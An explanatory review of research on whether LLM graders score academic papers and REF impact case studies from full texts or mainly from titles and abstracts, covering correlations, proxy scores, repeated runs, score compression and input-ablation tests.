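# Do LLM graders use the whole document or guess from the title and summary? How to test it, and what the tests have found

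## What an LLM grader does, and what guessing would mean

Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can score the quality of research papers and other long documents, and their scores agree moderately well with those of human experts. Several studies found that the agreement was just as good, or better, when the model was given only a document's title and summary.

Thelwall (2024), in *Evaluating Research Quality with Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT score only 51 information science articles, all of which he had written and scored himself. The amount of text hardly mattered: GPT-4o's scores had a correlation with his of 0.678 when it was given titles and abstracts and 0.675 when it was given nearly the full text, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Kousha and Thelwall (2024), in *Assessing the societal influence of academic research with ChatGPT*,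 found that titles and summaries gave the best match for 6,220 reports on the social benefits of research. They concluded that the model makes "an intelligent guess rather than fully assessing" each report. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, came to the same conclusion with 58 articles from one university department.

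The researchers in these studies inferred that the model was guessing from the fact that the summary was enough, but they did not observe it guessing. Nunkoo and Thelwall (2025), in *A Global South Strategy for Evaluating Research Value with ChatGPT*, make the same inference and suggest that the model might guess by matching the definition of quality against the summary, perhaps with some general knowledge of research or society. Whether the inference holds depends on what a grader does with a document and on what "guess" means.

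### What goes in and what comes out

An LLM grader is a large language model asked to score a document and, usually, to write a report on it. It receives instructions, criteria and the document. For example, Thelwall told ChatGPT that it was an academic expert, asked for a score with detailed reasons, and set out the criteria that the UK gives its own assessors. He then added a one-line request to score the following article, and the article itself.

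The LLM grader returns a written report with a score somewhere in it. Thelwall wrote a program to extract the score. If a report gave a range, such as 3* to 4*, the program took the midpoint. If it gave separate marks for each criterion but no overall score, the program averaged them. The same article can get a different score on each run, so Thelwall ran every article 30 times and used the mean.

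An LLM grader's report reads like an assessment even when the grader had little to assess. Langfeldt and colleagues describe an 800-word ChatGPT report on a 180-word abstract. They also found that ChatGPT's reports often repeated phrases from the score definitions, such as "world-leading", which the human reviewers never used. When Thelwall once entered only the beginning of a title, "An experiment to ...", ChatGPT supplied a title about teaching methods in higher education and rated the imaginary paper 3*.

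### The criteria and documents of the REF

Thelwall's criteria came from the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of university research, which most of the studies above also used. Its panels of senior academics score research outputs, such as journal articles, and accounts of the impact of research on the world, among other things. Outputs counted for 60% of the 2021 result and impact for 25%, according to the University of Oxford's *REF 2021 Guidance and Framework*.

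Articles are judged on originality, significance and rigour. Originality is how far the work makes an important and innovative contribution to knowledge in its field. Significance is its influence, or capacity for influence, on scholarly thought, policy or practice. Rigour covers intellectual coherence and the use of robust and appropriate methods, sources and analyses. On these criteria, a 4* article is world-leading, a 3* article is internationally excellent but short of the highest standards, a 2* article is recognised internationally and a 1* article is recognised nationally. An abstract can provide much of the evidence that a study is new or important but, as Thelwall notes, it contains too little information to check rigour thoroughly.

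The impact case study is a document of at most five pages about the benefits of research outside academia. Universities submitted 6,781 of them in 2021, according to REF 2021's *What is REF impact?* The template, REF's *Annex G*, gives the parts and their suggested maximum lengths:

- a summary of the impact (100 words)
- the underpinning research (500 words)
- references to that research (six)
- details of the impact, with supporting evidence (750 words)
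- outside sources that could corroborate it (ten)

The summary makes up about 7% of the prose. The score here depends on reach, meaning how many and how varied the beneficiaries are, and significance, meaning how deeply the research changed things for them. It does not depend on originality or rigour. Panels judge reach and significance together, on a scale from 4* for outstanding impacts down to 1* for recognised but modest ones.

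Under a rule in the template, panels must judge a case study on the information in it, without following up references or relying on what members already know. The listed sources are only for audit, so human assessors also work from the text. Assessing a case study properly means checking whether the details support the claims. An LLM grader with the full document could in principle do this too, so a fair test can require it.

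### How researchers measure agreement

Most of these studies report a rank correlation, usually Spearman's. It compares two orderings of the same documents and ignores the scores themselves. If the experts and the grader put the documents in exactly the same order, the rank correlation is 1. If one order is the reverse of the other it is -1, and if the orders have nothing to do with each other it is around 0. When there are no ties, the formula is

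ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of documents and d is the gap between a document's two ranks. Take five papers, and let the grader swap the experts' first and second places and also their fourth and fifth. Four papers are then one place out, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8.

Researchers like this measure because graders tend to bunch their scores near the upper middle of the scale. A grader that puts every paper between 3.0 and 3.3 can still have the order right. The price is that a good rank correlation says little about any single score. GPT-4o's scores from abstracts, the ones that correlated at 0.678 with Thelwall's own, missed his by 0.62 of a star on average. That is only 14% better than giving all 51 papers his average score of 2.75. (Kousha and Thelwall's study of case studies used a different measure, Pearson's correlation, which works on the scores and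 asks how close they lie to a straight line.)

Neither measure shows where a grader's ordering comes from.

### Three questions about a score

Let T be a document's title and summary, and let B be its body, which is everything after them, including methods, results and sources. S(T, B) is the grader's average score over repeated runs with the same model and instructions. S(T, ∅) is the average score when the grader gets no body.

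Sufficiency means that T alone predicts expert scores, so that S(T, ∅) puts a set of documents in the order the experts chose. Thelwall's 0.678 measures this. Invariance means that S stays the same when only the wording of T changes. If an editor makes the abstract bolder or plainer without adding or removing evidence, S should not change. Sensitivity means that S falls when B gets worse, for instance when someone edits the methods so that the study no longer supports its conclusion.

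A grader can pass one of these tests and fail another. Imagine a paper on a trial of a sleep app with 200 nurses, half of whom got the app. The abstract reports that the app reduced insomnia. One edited copy has the same body but an abstract that calls the trial groundbreaking and the first of its kind. Another copy keeps the original abstract, but its methods section now reveals that 70 of the 100 nurses with the app dropped out and that the analysis left them out. Two invented graders score all the versions:

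| Version | Grader 1 | Grader 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Bolder abstract, same body | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Same abstract, damaged body | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Grader 1 passes on invariance and fails badly on sensitivity. Grader 2's score responds to the dropouts, but also to the adjectives. Either might do well on sufficiency, which can't be judged from one paper because it depends on how scores across a whole set of papers compare with the experts' scores.

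Guessing is a serious fault when a grader behaves like Grader 1, whose score S depends only on T and would stay the same even if B got much worse. A sufficiency test cannot show this by itself, because it gives the grader only T, leaving no body to overlook.

### Four explanations of a good score

Suppose that a grader does match the experts. At least four mechanisms could be behind it, and nothing stops them from working together.

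The grader may weigh the evidence by checking whether a paper's methods and results support its claims. Recent AI systems can do much of this. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists compared human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. AI reviewers with access to the full source, the code and other literature raised significant issues at a higher rate than a paper's best human reviewer, though more of their points were wrong. The scientists judged the best AI reviewer, GPT-5.2, at least equal to the top-rated human on 48.6% of the papers. But those systems had tools and wrote criticisms, so the results don't show that a model weighs evidence when it gets one request for a score. The grader in *Kurate* (Vowels and Cummins, 2026) makes the weighing easier to check by linking each judgement to the passage it is based on, in the paper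 or in related documents such as a trial's registration.

There is less reason to be confident in older and smaller models. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and Katsirea (2025), in *Does ChatGPT ignore article retractions and other reliability concerns?*, had GPT-4o-mini evaluate 217 retracted or otherwise suspect studies 30 times each. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error, and the model gave 190 relatively high scores. This is weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because some faults, such as invented data, may be impossible for any reader to detect from the paper alone.

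The grader may instead accept authors' claims about their own work. For example, it may give a higher originality mark because the abstract describes the study as the first of its kind. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) found that abstracts with phrases such as "the first evidence" had higher average scores in all four of the REF's broad subject groups, and that the gap was wider for originality than for significance or rigour. This could be because the grader accepts the claims, or because papers that claim to be new more often are. Many authors describe their work fairly, so a grader that relies on their claims can still agree well with experts. Its scores should rise, however, when someone makes the claims bolder without changing the evidence.

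A grader could guess a score from topic and style without using any of the document's claims. A surface cue is a feature that can go with quality but does not establish it, such as length, confident wording, subject or institution. If trials with random assignment tend to be better than other health studies, a grader that rewards any mention of one will often be right. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) describes the suspicion that LLMs are "cheating" by using attributes of a document that are unrelated to its quality. Such cues can also appear outside the summary. *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?* (2026) reports that scores are generally higher when models get the full text, though other research has not found those scores more accurate. It suggests that models cannot follow complex methods and guess that they are good because they are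 described in a lot of detail. If so, S depends on B but not on the quality of the evidence in B.

Finally, the grader's score may draw on training data that included the document or what people wrote about it. Thelwall's *Do Large Language Models Know Basic Facts about Journal Articles?* tested this by giving GPT-4o-mini the titles and abstracts of 64,055 articles from 2021 and asking for basic facts about each. It named the right journal for 2.7% of a set of uncited articles and for 32.6% of the most cited ones. A model that cannot name an article's journal is unlikely to have memorized what experts thought of the article. The larger GPT-4.1 named the right journal for 56.8% of the most cited articles, so memorization is harder to rule out for famous papers and big models. A grader that can search the web is a different case, because it can look the paper up.

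### When relying on the summary is no mistake

An honest summary gives the study's design, number of participants, effect size and main weakness. A grader that reads only this summary is still responding indirectly to the body, because a worse study would have had a worse summary. Langfeldt and colleagues list this among the possible reasons why abstracts do as well as full texts. They suggest that the abstract of a published article may sum up a value that peer reviewers have already confirmed. Thelwall adds that the full text may hinder grading because it surrounds the main contribution with less important details.

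Grading from the summary fails when the summary doesn't match the body. Kousha and Thelwall (2026) point out that a grader using only the abstract can detect a claim of originality but cannot verify it. In the invented sleep trial, Grader 1 was right about the original paper but wrong about the copy whose abstract didn't mention that 70 nurses dropped out. If the abstract had included that number, Grader 1 might well have marked the trial down too, without using the methods section.

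## Choosing documents, reference scores and the number of runs

To compare scores from summaries with scores from full documents, researchers have to choose the documents, find human scores for them, decide how many times to run the grader and convert everything into text the model can take. Some of these choices change the correlation with human scores far more than adding the body text did in Thelwall's study of his own 51 articles.

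### Where the human scores come from

The ideal reference score comes from an independent expert who has read the whole document, but such scores are scarce. Thelwall and Yaghi (2024), in *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?*, explain that the REF assessed 185,594 outputs in 2021 but destroyed the individual scores as a matter of policy. It published only how many of each department's outputs reached each star level.

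Langfeldt and colleagues avoided this problem by using ratings that a university department had given to 58 individual articles and never made public. Two reviewers from the department read each article, and a senior team settled the rating. However, staff had put forward what they considered their best work, and only three articles had the lowest rating. A narrow range of quality tends to lower a correlation, because the grader has to distinguish between papers of similar quality.

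Thelwall's 51 articles had a wider range of quality because they included some that journals had rejected and some he had never submitted. They were also on similar topics, which makes it harder for a grader to do well by favouring certain subjects. However, he scored the articles himself, so a high correlation might only mean that the model's scores match one author's view of his own work.

Thelwall and Mohammadi (2025), in *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles*, used another set of scores from one person. Thelwall scored 2,780 articles by other people in six health and life science fields, although he is not an expert in any of them. They defend this partly by arguing that the importance of such work is often clear from the abstract. This is a problem for a test of guessing, because a grader that sees only the abstract has an advantage if the human scorer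 relies on the abstract too. Thelwall and Yaghi suspect that REF experts may also rely on the abstract when a paper is outside their specialism.

### What a departmental average does to a correlation

Most large studies give each article a proxy score, which is the average score of the department that submitted it. If 90% of a department's outputs scored 4* and 10% scored 3*, each of its articles gets 3.9*.

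This lowers the correlation even for a perfect grader, because the average hides all differences within a department. Suppose that department A has four articles with true scores of 4, 4, 3 and 3, and department B has four with 3, 3, 2 and 2. The proxy is 3.5 for everything from A and 2.5 for everything from B. A grader that gives all eight articles their true scores has a correlation of only 0.71 with the proxy. As long as the grader's errors have nothing to do with the department, the general rule for Pearson's correlation is

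correlation with proxy = correlation with true scores × ceiling

where the ceiling is the correlation between the true scores and the proxy. With a ceiling of 0.71, a grader that really correlates at 0.60 appears to correlate at 0.42.

The proxy lowers the correlations for summaries and for full texts by the same factor, so it can still show which is higher. Thelwall and Mohammadi defend it on similar grounds, as a way to compare models. But it also shrinks the difference between the two correlations, so a true difference of 0.10 would appear as 0.07, which takes more articles to detect.

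The condition about errors is the weak point. *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* (2026) warns that a proxy can mislead if ChatGPT favours a type of research that one department produces more than others. Thelwall and Yaghi found a likely case. They had GPT-4o-mini score titles and abstracts from all 34 REF fields, and estimated each field's ceiling by randomly drawing article scores from the departments' published results 1,000 times. In many fields the model came so close to the ceiling that they considered the result implausible.

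The highest correlation, 0.78, was in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience. The articles from the top department, at Imperial College London, seemed to be mostly neuroscience. Those from the lowest-scoring departments included social science, such as a study of psychotherapists who worked remotely during the pandemic. A grader that scored neuroscience above social science would do well on this set even if it couldn't tell a good neuroscience paper from a bad one.

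The choice of articles also raised the model's correlations. Thelwall and Yaghi usually took 100 articles from the highest-scoring departments in a field and 100 from the lowest, with average scores of about 3.5 and 2.5. They expected lower correlations if the articles came from all departments.

Some evidence suggests that departmental averages are a safe proxy for individual scores for certain purposes. *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* examined how scores relate to features such as sentence length, and found similar patterns with both kinds of score for 39,832 articles. But the articles were all in health and life sciences, and the comparison did not involve removing the body of any document.

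### Why researchers average repeated scores

Scores vary between runs because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, suggest that the average score across runs is useful because it captures how certain the model is. If one article gets 3* on all 30 runs and another gets 3* on 25 runs and 4* on five, their averages are 3.00 and 3.17. A single run would probably have given both 3*.

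Averaging several runs can raise the correlation substantially. *Evaluating the Predictive Capacity of ChatGPT for Academic Peer Review Outcomes* (Thelwall and Yaghi, 2024) cites correlations of 0.38 for a single run and 0.67 for the average of 30 runs on Thelwall's 51 articles. In an earlier trial with the same articles and GPT-4, averaging 15 runs raised the correlation from 0.20 to 0.51.

Each extra run adds less than the one before. If a run gives the model's stable opinion plus random noise, the correlation for the average of n runs is roughly

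r(n) = r(∞) / √(1 + k/n)

where r(∞) is the correlation after endless runs and k is the variance of the noise in one run divided by the variance of the stable opinions. The figures of 0.38 and 0.67 imply that k is about 2.4 and r(∞) about 0.70. Five runs would then give about 0.57 and ten about 0.63, so the first five runs provide two-thirds of the gain from 30. This fits Thelwall's advice that five runs are enough for general purposes and that more are worthwhile when precision matters. Thelwall and Mohammadi found that the average of five runs beat a single run in all 16 of the comparisons they made.

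Averaging helps more when the runs differ more. *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025) reports that averaging five runs raised the correlation by 8% for Google's Gemini, which gave only 45% of articles the same score every time. The gain was much smaller for Gemma, a smaller Google model.

An alternative is to use the model's probabilities. Some systems report how likely each possible next word was, including the scores that the model did not give. In one of Thelwall and Yang's examples, the model answered 3* with a probability of 99.7%, and nearly all the rest was on 2*, so the weighted average was 2.997. Across 96,800 articles, this method matched the proxy scores slightly better than ordinary averaging. Asking ChatGPT to state the percentages itself worked badly. For health and life science articles, more than half of the answers were the same list: 10% for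 1*, 20% for 2*, 40% for 3* and 30% for 4*.

Averaging scores over more runs reduces random variation but not consistent bias. If a model always rewards confident wording, the average of 30 runs will show that preference more clearly than a single run. In a few arts and humanities fields, Thelwall and Yaghi found that the correlation fell as they added runs.

More runs also cannot make up for too few documents. With 51 articles, a correlation of 0.68 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.8, however many times the model scores each article. With 58 articles, Langfeldt and colleagues could not show statistically which model or type of input was best.

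### When nearly every document gets the same score

Score compression is the tendency of a grader to give nearly all documents the same few scores. An extreme case comes from F1000Research, a platform that publishes papers before review and then posts the reviewers' verdicts. Thelwall and Yaghi counted "Approved" as 1, "Approved with Reservations" as 0.5 and "Not Approved" as 0. They chose 250 papers so that the reviewers' average verdicts were evenly spread, and ran GPT-4o-mini 30 times on each. This is how many papers received each combination of scores:

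| Model's average | Reviewers: 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.117 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.483 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 48 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 49 |
| 0.517 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.533 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model gave 244 of the 250 papers an average of exactly 0.5. These papers tie in a rank correlation, so the result depends almost entirely on the other six. Five of those six differ from 0.5 by an amount that one or two runs could produce. Both reviewers had rejected the paper with the highest score.

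The rank correlation for this table is 0.00. If the reviewers had approved that top paper and rejected one of the approved papers in the 0.5 row, the correlation would have been 0.07. The study labels the table as full-text input, but it reports a correlation of 0.00 for titles and abstracts and 0.09 for full texts. When a grader barely distinguishes between the papers, similar correlations for the two inputs are weak evidence about whether it uses the body.

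Scores can also be too high without lowering a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. Thelwall and Yaghi tested the same model on 250 papers submitted to the 2017 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a machine learning conference. With full texts, the model's average score was 8.04, while the reviewers' average was 5.66. The different scales may explain part of the gap, since the reviewers' scores ran from 1 to 9 and the prompt asked for scores from 1 to 10.

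The ICLR scores were also bunched, with 147 papers between 8.01 and 8.5, but the averages still differed in their decimals and correlated moderately with the reviewers' scores. Bunching does the most harm when it produces exact ties, or differences so small that another set of runs would reverse them.

Rescaling can spread out bunched scores, but it does not improve their order. Thelwall found that multiplying GPT-4o's average by 2.05 and subtracting 3.4 brought it closest to his own scale. An average of 3.0 becomes 2.75, and 3.3 becomes about 3.4. This cut the typical error from 0.62 of a star to 0.50. However, he fitted the formula to the same 51 articles, so it would probably do worse on new ones. *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* avoids different scales by converting both sets of scores to percentile ranks within each field.

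### Turning documents into text

Converting a paper to text can lose or garble the tables, figures and equations in its body, but it usually leaves the abstract intact because the abstract is plain prose. Poor conversion therefore harms the full-text condition much more than the summary condition, and can make the body look less useful than it is.

Thelwall left the tables, figures and references out of his full-text condition, reasoning that the prose would mention any core information in the tables and figures. The program that converted his PDF files often misidentified where paragraphs began, so he had to clean every converted text by hand.

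Thelwall and Yaghi also removed figures, and many of the equations in their ICLR and F1000Research papers became meaningless strings of symbols. They accepted this partly because they assumed that ChatGPT would not check the equations. That assumption is a problem in a test of guessing, which is meant to measure whether the grader checks the evidence.

The damage was worse for papers from SciPost Physics, a journal that publishes its reviewers' scores. Thelwall and Yaghi therefore used the papers' source files, which contain the equations as typesetting code, instead of the converted text. These files were available for only 104 of the 250 papers. The model declined to give a score on 4% of attempts. In one report, it described the article as seeming to consist largely of formatting commands and gave it the lowest mark for originality, which reflects the file format rather than the physics.

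Langfeldt and colleagues handled this more carefully. They excluded formula-heavy conference papers before running any model, and tested four inputs: the title and abstract, the text without figures or references, the text with references, and the complete PDF. Only the PDF contained everything a human reviewer would see. But the ChatGPT interface they used did not accept PDFs, so they could test PDFs only with Gemini. Gemini hardly distinguished between the articles, giving a score of 3 in 1,657 of 1,740 runs.

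Publishers' structured files, where they exist, are a better source than PDFs. The publisher MDPI provided its journals in such a format for *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026). A researcher can check a converted file by asking the model for a few numbers that appear only in the tables. If the model cannot find them, the test does not yet cover the full document.

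### What the model may already know

Many of these documents and some of their scores were public before the models were trained. Reviewers' scores for ICLR, F1000Research and SciPost papers and the REF's departmental results are online. A model's training data may also have included praise for famous papers or retraction notices for others.

A model's memory of a paper is a particular problem when comparing summaries with full texts, because the title can be enough to identify the paper. If the model relies on what it learned about the paper in training, it may grade as well from the summary as from the full text without assessing either.

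For the departmental proxy, a model would have to connect an article with its university and then with that department's result. Thelwall considers this extremely unlikely for GPT-4o-mini, because it can seldom identify where an article comes from. Even for highly cited articles, it correctly named an author's institution only 13.6% of the time. The larger GPT-4.1 did so 18.5% of the time, so researchers should repeat the check for each new model.

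However, a model that cannot recall a fact about an article, such as its journal, could still be influenced by what it read about the article in training. Thelwall notes that such reading may make a positive or negative response more likely.

Retractions show how patchy this knowledge is. Thelwall asked three downloadable models, without web access, about 161 high-profile articles that journals had retracted well before the models' training ended. The models identified 12% to 18% of them as retracted, and usually gave wrong or very general reasons. They wrongly identified only about 0.1% of unretracted articles as retracted, so they had learned something about a minority of the retractions. The comparison set also mistakenly included three retracted articles with "RETRACTED:" in their titles. Given the full texts, the models identified these in eight of nine attempts, which suggests that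 a label left in the text can reveal far more than memory does.

The safest remedy is to use documents or scores that have never been public. Thelwall had never disclosed his scores for the 51 articles, and Langfeldt and colleagues used private ratings and removed author and journal names from the PDFs. Of the two, unpublished documents are safer, because a model can still recognise a well-known paper when its scores are private.

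Another option is to use papers that appeared after the model's training ended. Thelwall and Mohammadi point out that an idea that was new in 2014 may no longer look new to a model trained a decade later, and using recent papers also avoids this problem. But recent papers often have no expert scores yet, so someone has to pay experts to score them.

Researchers can also ask the model for details of each article, such as its journal, with web search switched off. When Thelwall asked GPT-4o-mini to "report" these details, it often left them blank, so he asked it to "guess" instead. However, a correct guess doesn't prove that the model has memorised the article. The model named the right journal for 41.7% of articles in *Physical Review B*, but most of them were not especially famous, and it may have inferred the journal from their subject. It also helps to compare the results for articles the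 model seems to recognise with the results for the rest.

### A checklist for a sound test

- Use the same documents, model, instructions and number of runs for every input.
- Choose documents from one field with a wide range of quality, and enough of them to detect a small difference.
- Use individual scores from independent experts who read the full documents. If only a departmental proxy is available, estimate its ceiling and check whether strong and weak departments study different topics.
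- Run the grader at least five times per document, and more if it nearly always repeats itself.
- Publish the spread of scores and the number of ties next to the correlation and its confidence interval.
- Keep tables, figures and equations in the full text, and check the converted files by hand.
- Remove names and retraction labels, switch off web search, and test what the model already knows. Where possible, include documents that it cannot have seen.

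## Scoring the title, the summary and the full document separately

In an input ablation, researchers have the grader score the same documents several times, with different parts left out each time. They compare S(T, ∅), the grader's score from the title and summary, with S(T, B), its score from the whole document. Most claims that LLM graders guess are based on such tests. These tests take little work because nobody has to edit a document or collect new expert scores.

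### How to run an input ablation

The researcher prepares nested versions of each document: the title alone, the title and summary, and the full text. The model, instructions and number of runs stay the same. In Thelwall's study of 51 of his own articles, for each model, only the text after the request for a score changed.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of the text if anything else changes with it. Thelwall got higher correlations from abstracts than in his earlier GPT-4 trial, where he had uploaded the same articles as PDF or Word files through ChatGPT's website. He took this as a sign that full documents work less well, but the model, the interface and the file format had also changed, so the amount of text may explain little of the difference.

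Short inputs can also change what the model scores. When Thelwall sent only titles, ChatGPT sometimes replied that it had too little information, and he left those runs out of the average. For some titles and abstracts, ChatGPT scored originality and significance but not rigour, and he averaged the two marks. A score from an abstract can therefore cover only two of the three criteria covered by the full-text score. Researchers can avoid this by asking for every criterion in a fixed format, and they should report how many runs failed for each input.

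The instructions can also work better with one input than another. Thelwall compared seven sets of instructions, but only on abstracts. The full REF guidelines did best, but this comparison doesn't show whether they would also do best on full texts.

Most of these studies don't score the body without the summary, S(∅, B), which would be a useful test. If a grader does equally well from the summary and from the full document, it may have got nothing useful from the body, or the body may have repeated the information in the summary. Scoring the body alone would help to separate these explanations. Wu and colleagues (2025) came closest to this by testing different combinations of sections from papers submitted to ICLR, the machine learning conference. According to Kousha and Thelwall's work on novelty claims, the introduction, results and discussion together were the most useful for predicting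 reviewers' novelty scores, and the full text did not improve on them.

Last comes the question of whether a gap between two inputs is bigger than chance would produce. Checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap is the wrong test, because both correlations come from the same documents and the same expert scores. Williams's test allows for this. Let r₁ and r₂ be the correlations of the expert scores with the grader's scores from each input, and let r₁₂ be the correlation between the grader's two sets of scores. Then

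t = (r₁ − r₂) × √[ (n − 1)(1 + r₁₂) / ( 2D(n − 1)/(n − 3) + m²(1 − r₁₂)³ ) ]

where n is the number of documents, m is the mean of r₁ and r₂, and D = 1 − r₁² − r₂² − r₁₂² + 2r₁r₂r₁₂. Chance alone seldom takes t beyond 2 in either direction. (The test assumes Pearson's correlations, so it is only approximate for Spearman's.) When the grader's two sets of scores agree closely, the test can detect a smaller gap. Studies should therefore publish r₁₂, and few do.

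### Journal articles: close to a tie

Thelwall did publish it. He ran three models on his 51 articles in July 2024, with these results:

| Model | Input | Correlation with his scores | Mean score | Average error | Average error after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Title | 0.434 | 2.49 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Title and abstract | 0.674 | 2.75 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Nearly full text | 0.625 | 3.03 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
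| GPT-4o-mini | Title and abstract | 0.571 | 2.93 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Nearly full text | 0.506 | 3.22 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | Title and abstract | 0.678 | 2.99 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | Nearly full text | 0.675 | 3.16 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The paper reports two of these figures inconsistently. Its text gives 0.46 for titles, and its abstract gives 0.66 for GPT-4o-mini with abstracts.

Abstracts did best with every model, but their lead over the full text is too small to support Thelwall's conclusion that they are the best input. Williams's test gives t of about 0.7 for GPT-3.5, 0.6 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.1 for GPT-4o. With 51 articles, the gap in correlation would have to be at least 0.11 to 0.21, depending on the model, for the test to detect it. Confirming a gap of 0.05, like GPT-3.5's, would take around 450 articles. The difference between titles and abstracts is better supported,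 with t at about 2.1.

Scoring from the title alone still reached 0.43, which is remarkably high. A title reveals the topic and often the method, and Thelwall may well have given less ambitious titles to articles that journals had rejected or that he had never submitted.

In Thelwall's study, giving GPT-3.5 the full text instead of the abstract changed its ranking of the articles more than replacing it with GPT-4o did. GPT-3.5's scores from abstracts correlated at about 0.76 with its scores from full texts, and at 0.875 with GPT-4o's scores from abstracts. Thelwall took the 0.76 correlation to mean that the full text makes little difference, but the full text did change the ranking, without bringing it closer to his own.

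The last two columns of the table show a separate problem with full texts, which look clearly worse when judged by average error. Giving every article Thelwall's average score of 2.75 would have come closer to his scores than GPT-4o-mini did from full texts. The models' scores rose above his when they had more text, which accounts for most of the disadvantage. It nearly disappeared after he rescaled each set of scores to fit his own.

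Langfeldt and colleagues ran the larger version of this test in March 2025, on their 58 articles from one department. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each scored the three plain-text inputs, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored those and the complete PDF, for a total of ten configurations with 30 runs each. The scores from all ten correlated positively with the department's ratings, and the correlations were statistically significant except for one, which was marginal. GPT-4o produced the three highest correlations. No input was consistently best or worst.

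The PDF, the only complete input, had the third-lowest correlation of the ten. Langfeldt and colleagues say that this "tends to confirm that LLM scores are guesses rather than judgments". However, only Gemini received PDFs, and it gave almost every article the same score, which could explain the low correlation even if it did use the figures. Testing the effect of the PDF itself would have required having GPT-4o score the PDFs too.

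Langfeldt and colleagues also found neither of the patterns suggested by Thelwall's earlier work, that ChatGPT does better with abstracts and that Gemini does better with full texts. They suggest that the choice of input may matter little.

Kousha and Thelwall cite a later study, Thelwall and Ali's *Is ChatGPT as reliable as individual reviewers ...* (2026), for the finding that titles and abstracts give results at least as accurate as full texts. They also draw on it for the idea, which Thelwall had raised before, that the extra details in a full text distract models when they choose a score, though those details can help them write fuller feedback.

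### Impact case studies: the summary wins, but the scale runs out

Kousha and Thelwall ran a much larger test, on 6,220 impact case studies, and got a much clearer result. GPT-4o-mini scored five versions of each case study, five times per version. They compared its scores with the department's average impact score, a proxy for the case study's own score.

| Input | Correlation (Pearson's) | Mean score |
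|---|---|---|
| Title | 0.235 | 3.455 |
| Title and summary | 0.337 | 3.852 |
| Title, summary and details of the impact | 0.140 | 3.993 |
| The same plus the underpinning research | 0.147 | 3.996 |
| Everything, including references and sources | 0.175 | 3.996 |

Adding the 750-word account of the impact, the part human panels most need, nearly halved the correlation, from 0.337 to 0.175. With so many documents, that drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. The title alone also gave a higher correlation than the full case study.

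The mean scores may explain why. The scale stops at 4, and GPT-4o-mini gave 99% of the complete case studies a 4 on all five runs, while the experts' average was 3.24. Only about 60 of the 6,220 documents had any other score, so the correlation of 0.175 depends entirely on them. To produce a correlation that high, those few documents must have come from departments that scored well over one standard deviation below the rest. The few lower scores the model gave to complete case studies therefore seem to have been justified.

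The summary may therefore have given better results because the model was less certain about it and used more of the scale. One way to test this would be to make the instructions stricter until the scores for the complete documents spread out, and then compare the inputs again. Kousha and Thelwall wrote stricter instructions, which told the model to be "very strict", made the description of each star level more demanding and allowed half marks. But they tried them only on titles and summaries, where the mean score fell to 3.686 and the correlation rose slightly to 0.349, or 0.356 with 30 runs. The study therefore doesn't show how the complete case studies would have done under the same instructions.

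### Conference papers: one reversal and one small gain

The earliest of these ablations had the most lopsided result. In *Is LLM a Reliable Reviewer?* (2024), Zhou, Chen and Yu had a version of GPT-3.5 predict reviewers' scores for papers submitted to ICLR in 2017, on a scale from 1 to 5. According to Thelwall, the correlation between the predictions and the reviewers' scores was 0.282 when the model had only the abstract and 0.091 when it had the full text. He adds that it is unclear whether Zhou and colleagues combined different reviewers' scores for the same paper.

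Thelwall and Yaghi tested a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, on papers from the same conference and year and got the opposite result. The model's average scores over 30 runs correlated with the reviewers' scores at 0.38 for titles and abstracts and 0.46 for full texts, even though the full texts had missing figures and damaged equations. The two studies differ in the model, the number of runs, the instructions and the selection of papers, so the reversal could have several causes. It does show that the poor result for full texts in 2024 doesn't hold for ICLR papers in general.

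In their abstract, Thelwall and Yaghi call the rise from 0.38 to 0.46 significant, but the confidence intervals for the two inputs overlap. By Williams's test, a gap of 0.08 with 250 papers is significant only if the model's two sets of scores correlate at about 0.74 or higher. The same model's two sets correlated at 0.61 on Thelwall's 51 articles, so the gain for ICLR is plausible but unproven.

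Their results for SciPost Physics are harder to read, because the journal's reviewers score four qualities separately:

| Criterion | Correlation from title and abstract | With the full text |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | 0.25 | Lower |
| Originality | 0.25 | About the same |
| Significance | 0.20 | About the same |
| Clarity | 0.08 | Higher |

Two of these rows make sense, because an abstract usually tells readers what is new and why it matters but is a poor guide to whether the other 30 pages are clearly written. The row for validity is surprising, since a reader needs the full argument to check validity. Thelwall and Yaghi suggest that the model tried to follow the argument but was confused by the mathematics, the typesetting code or both.

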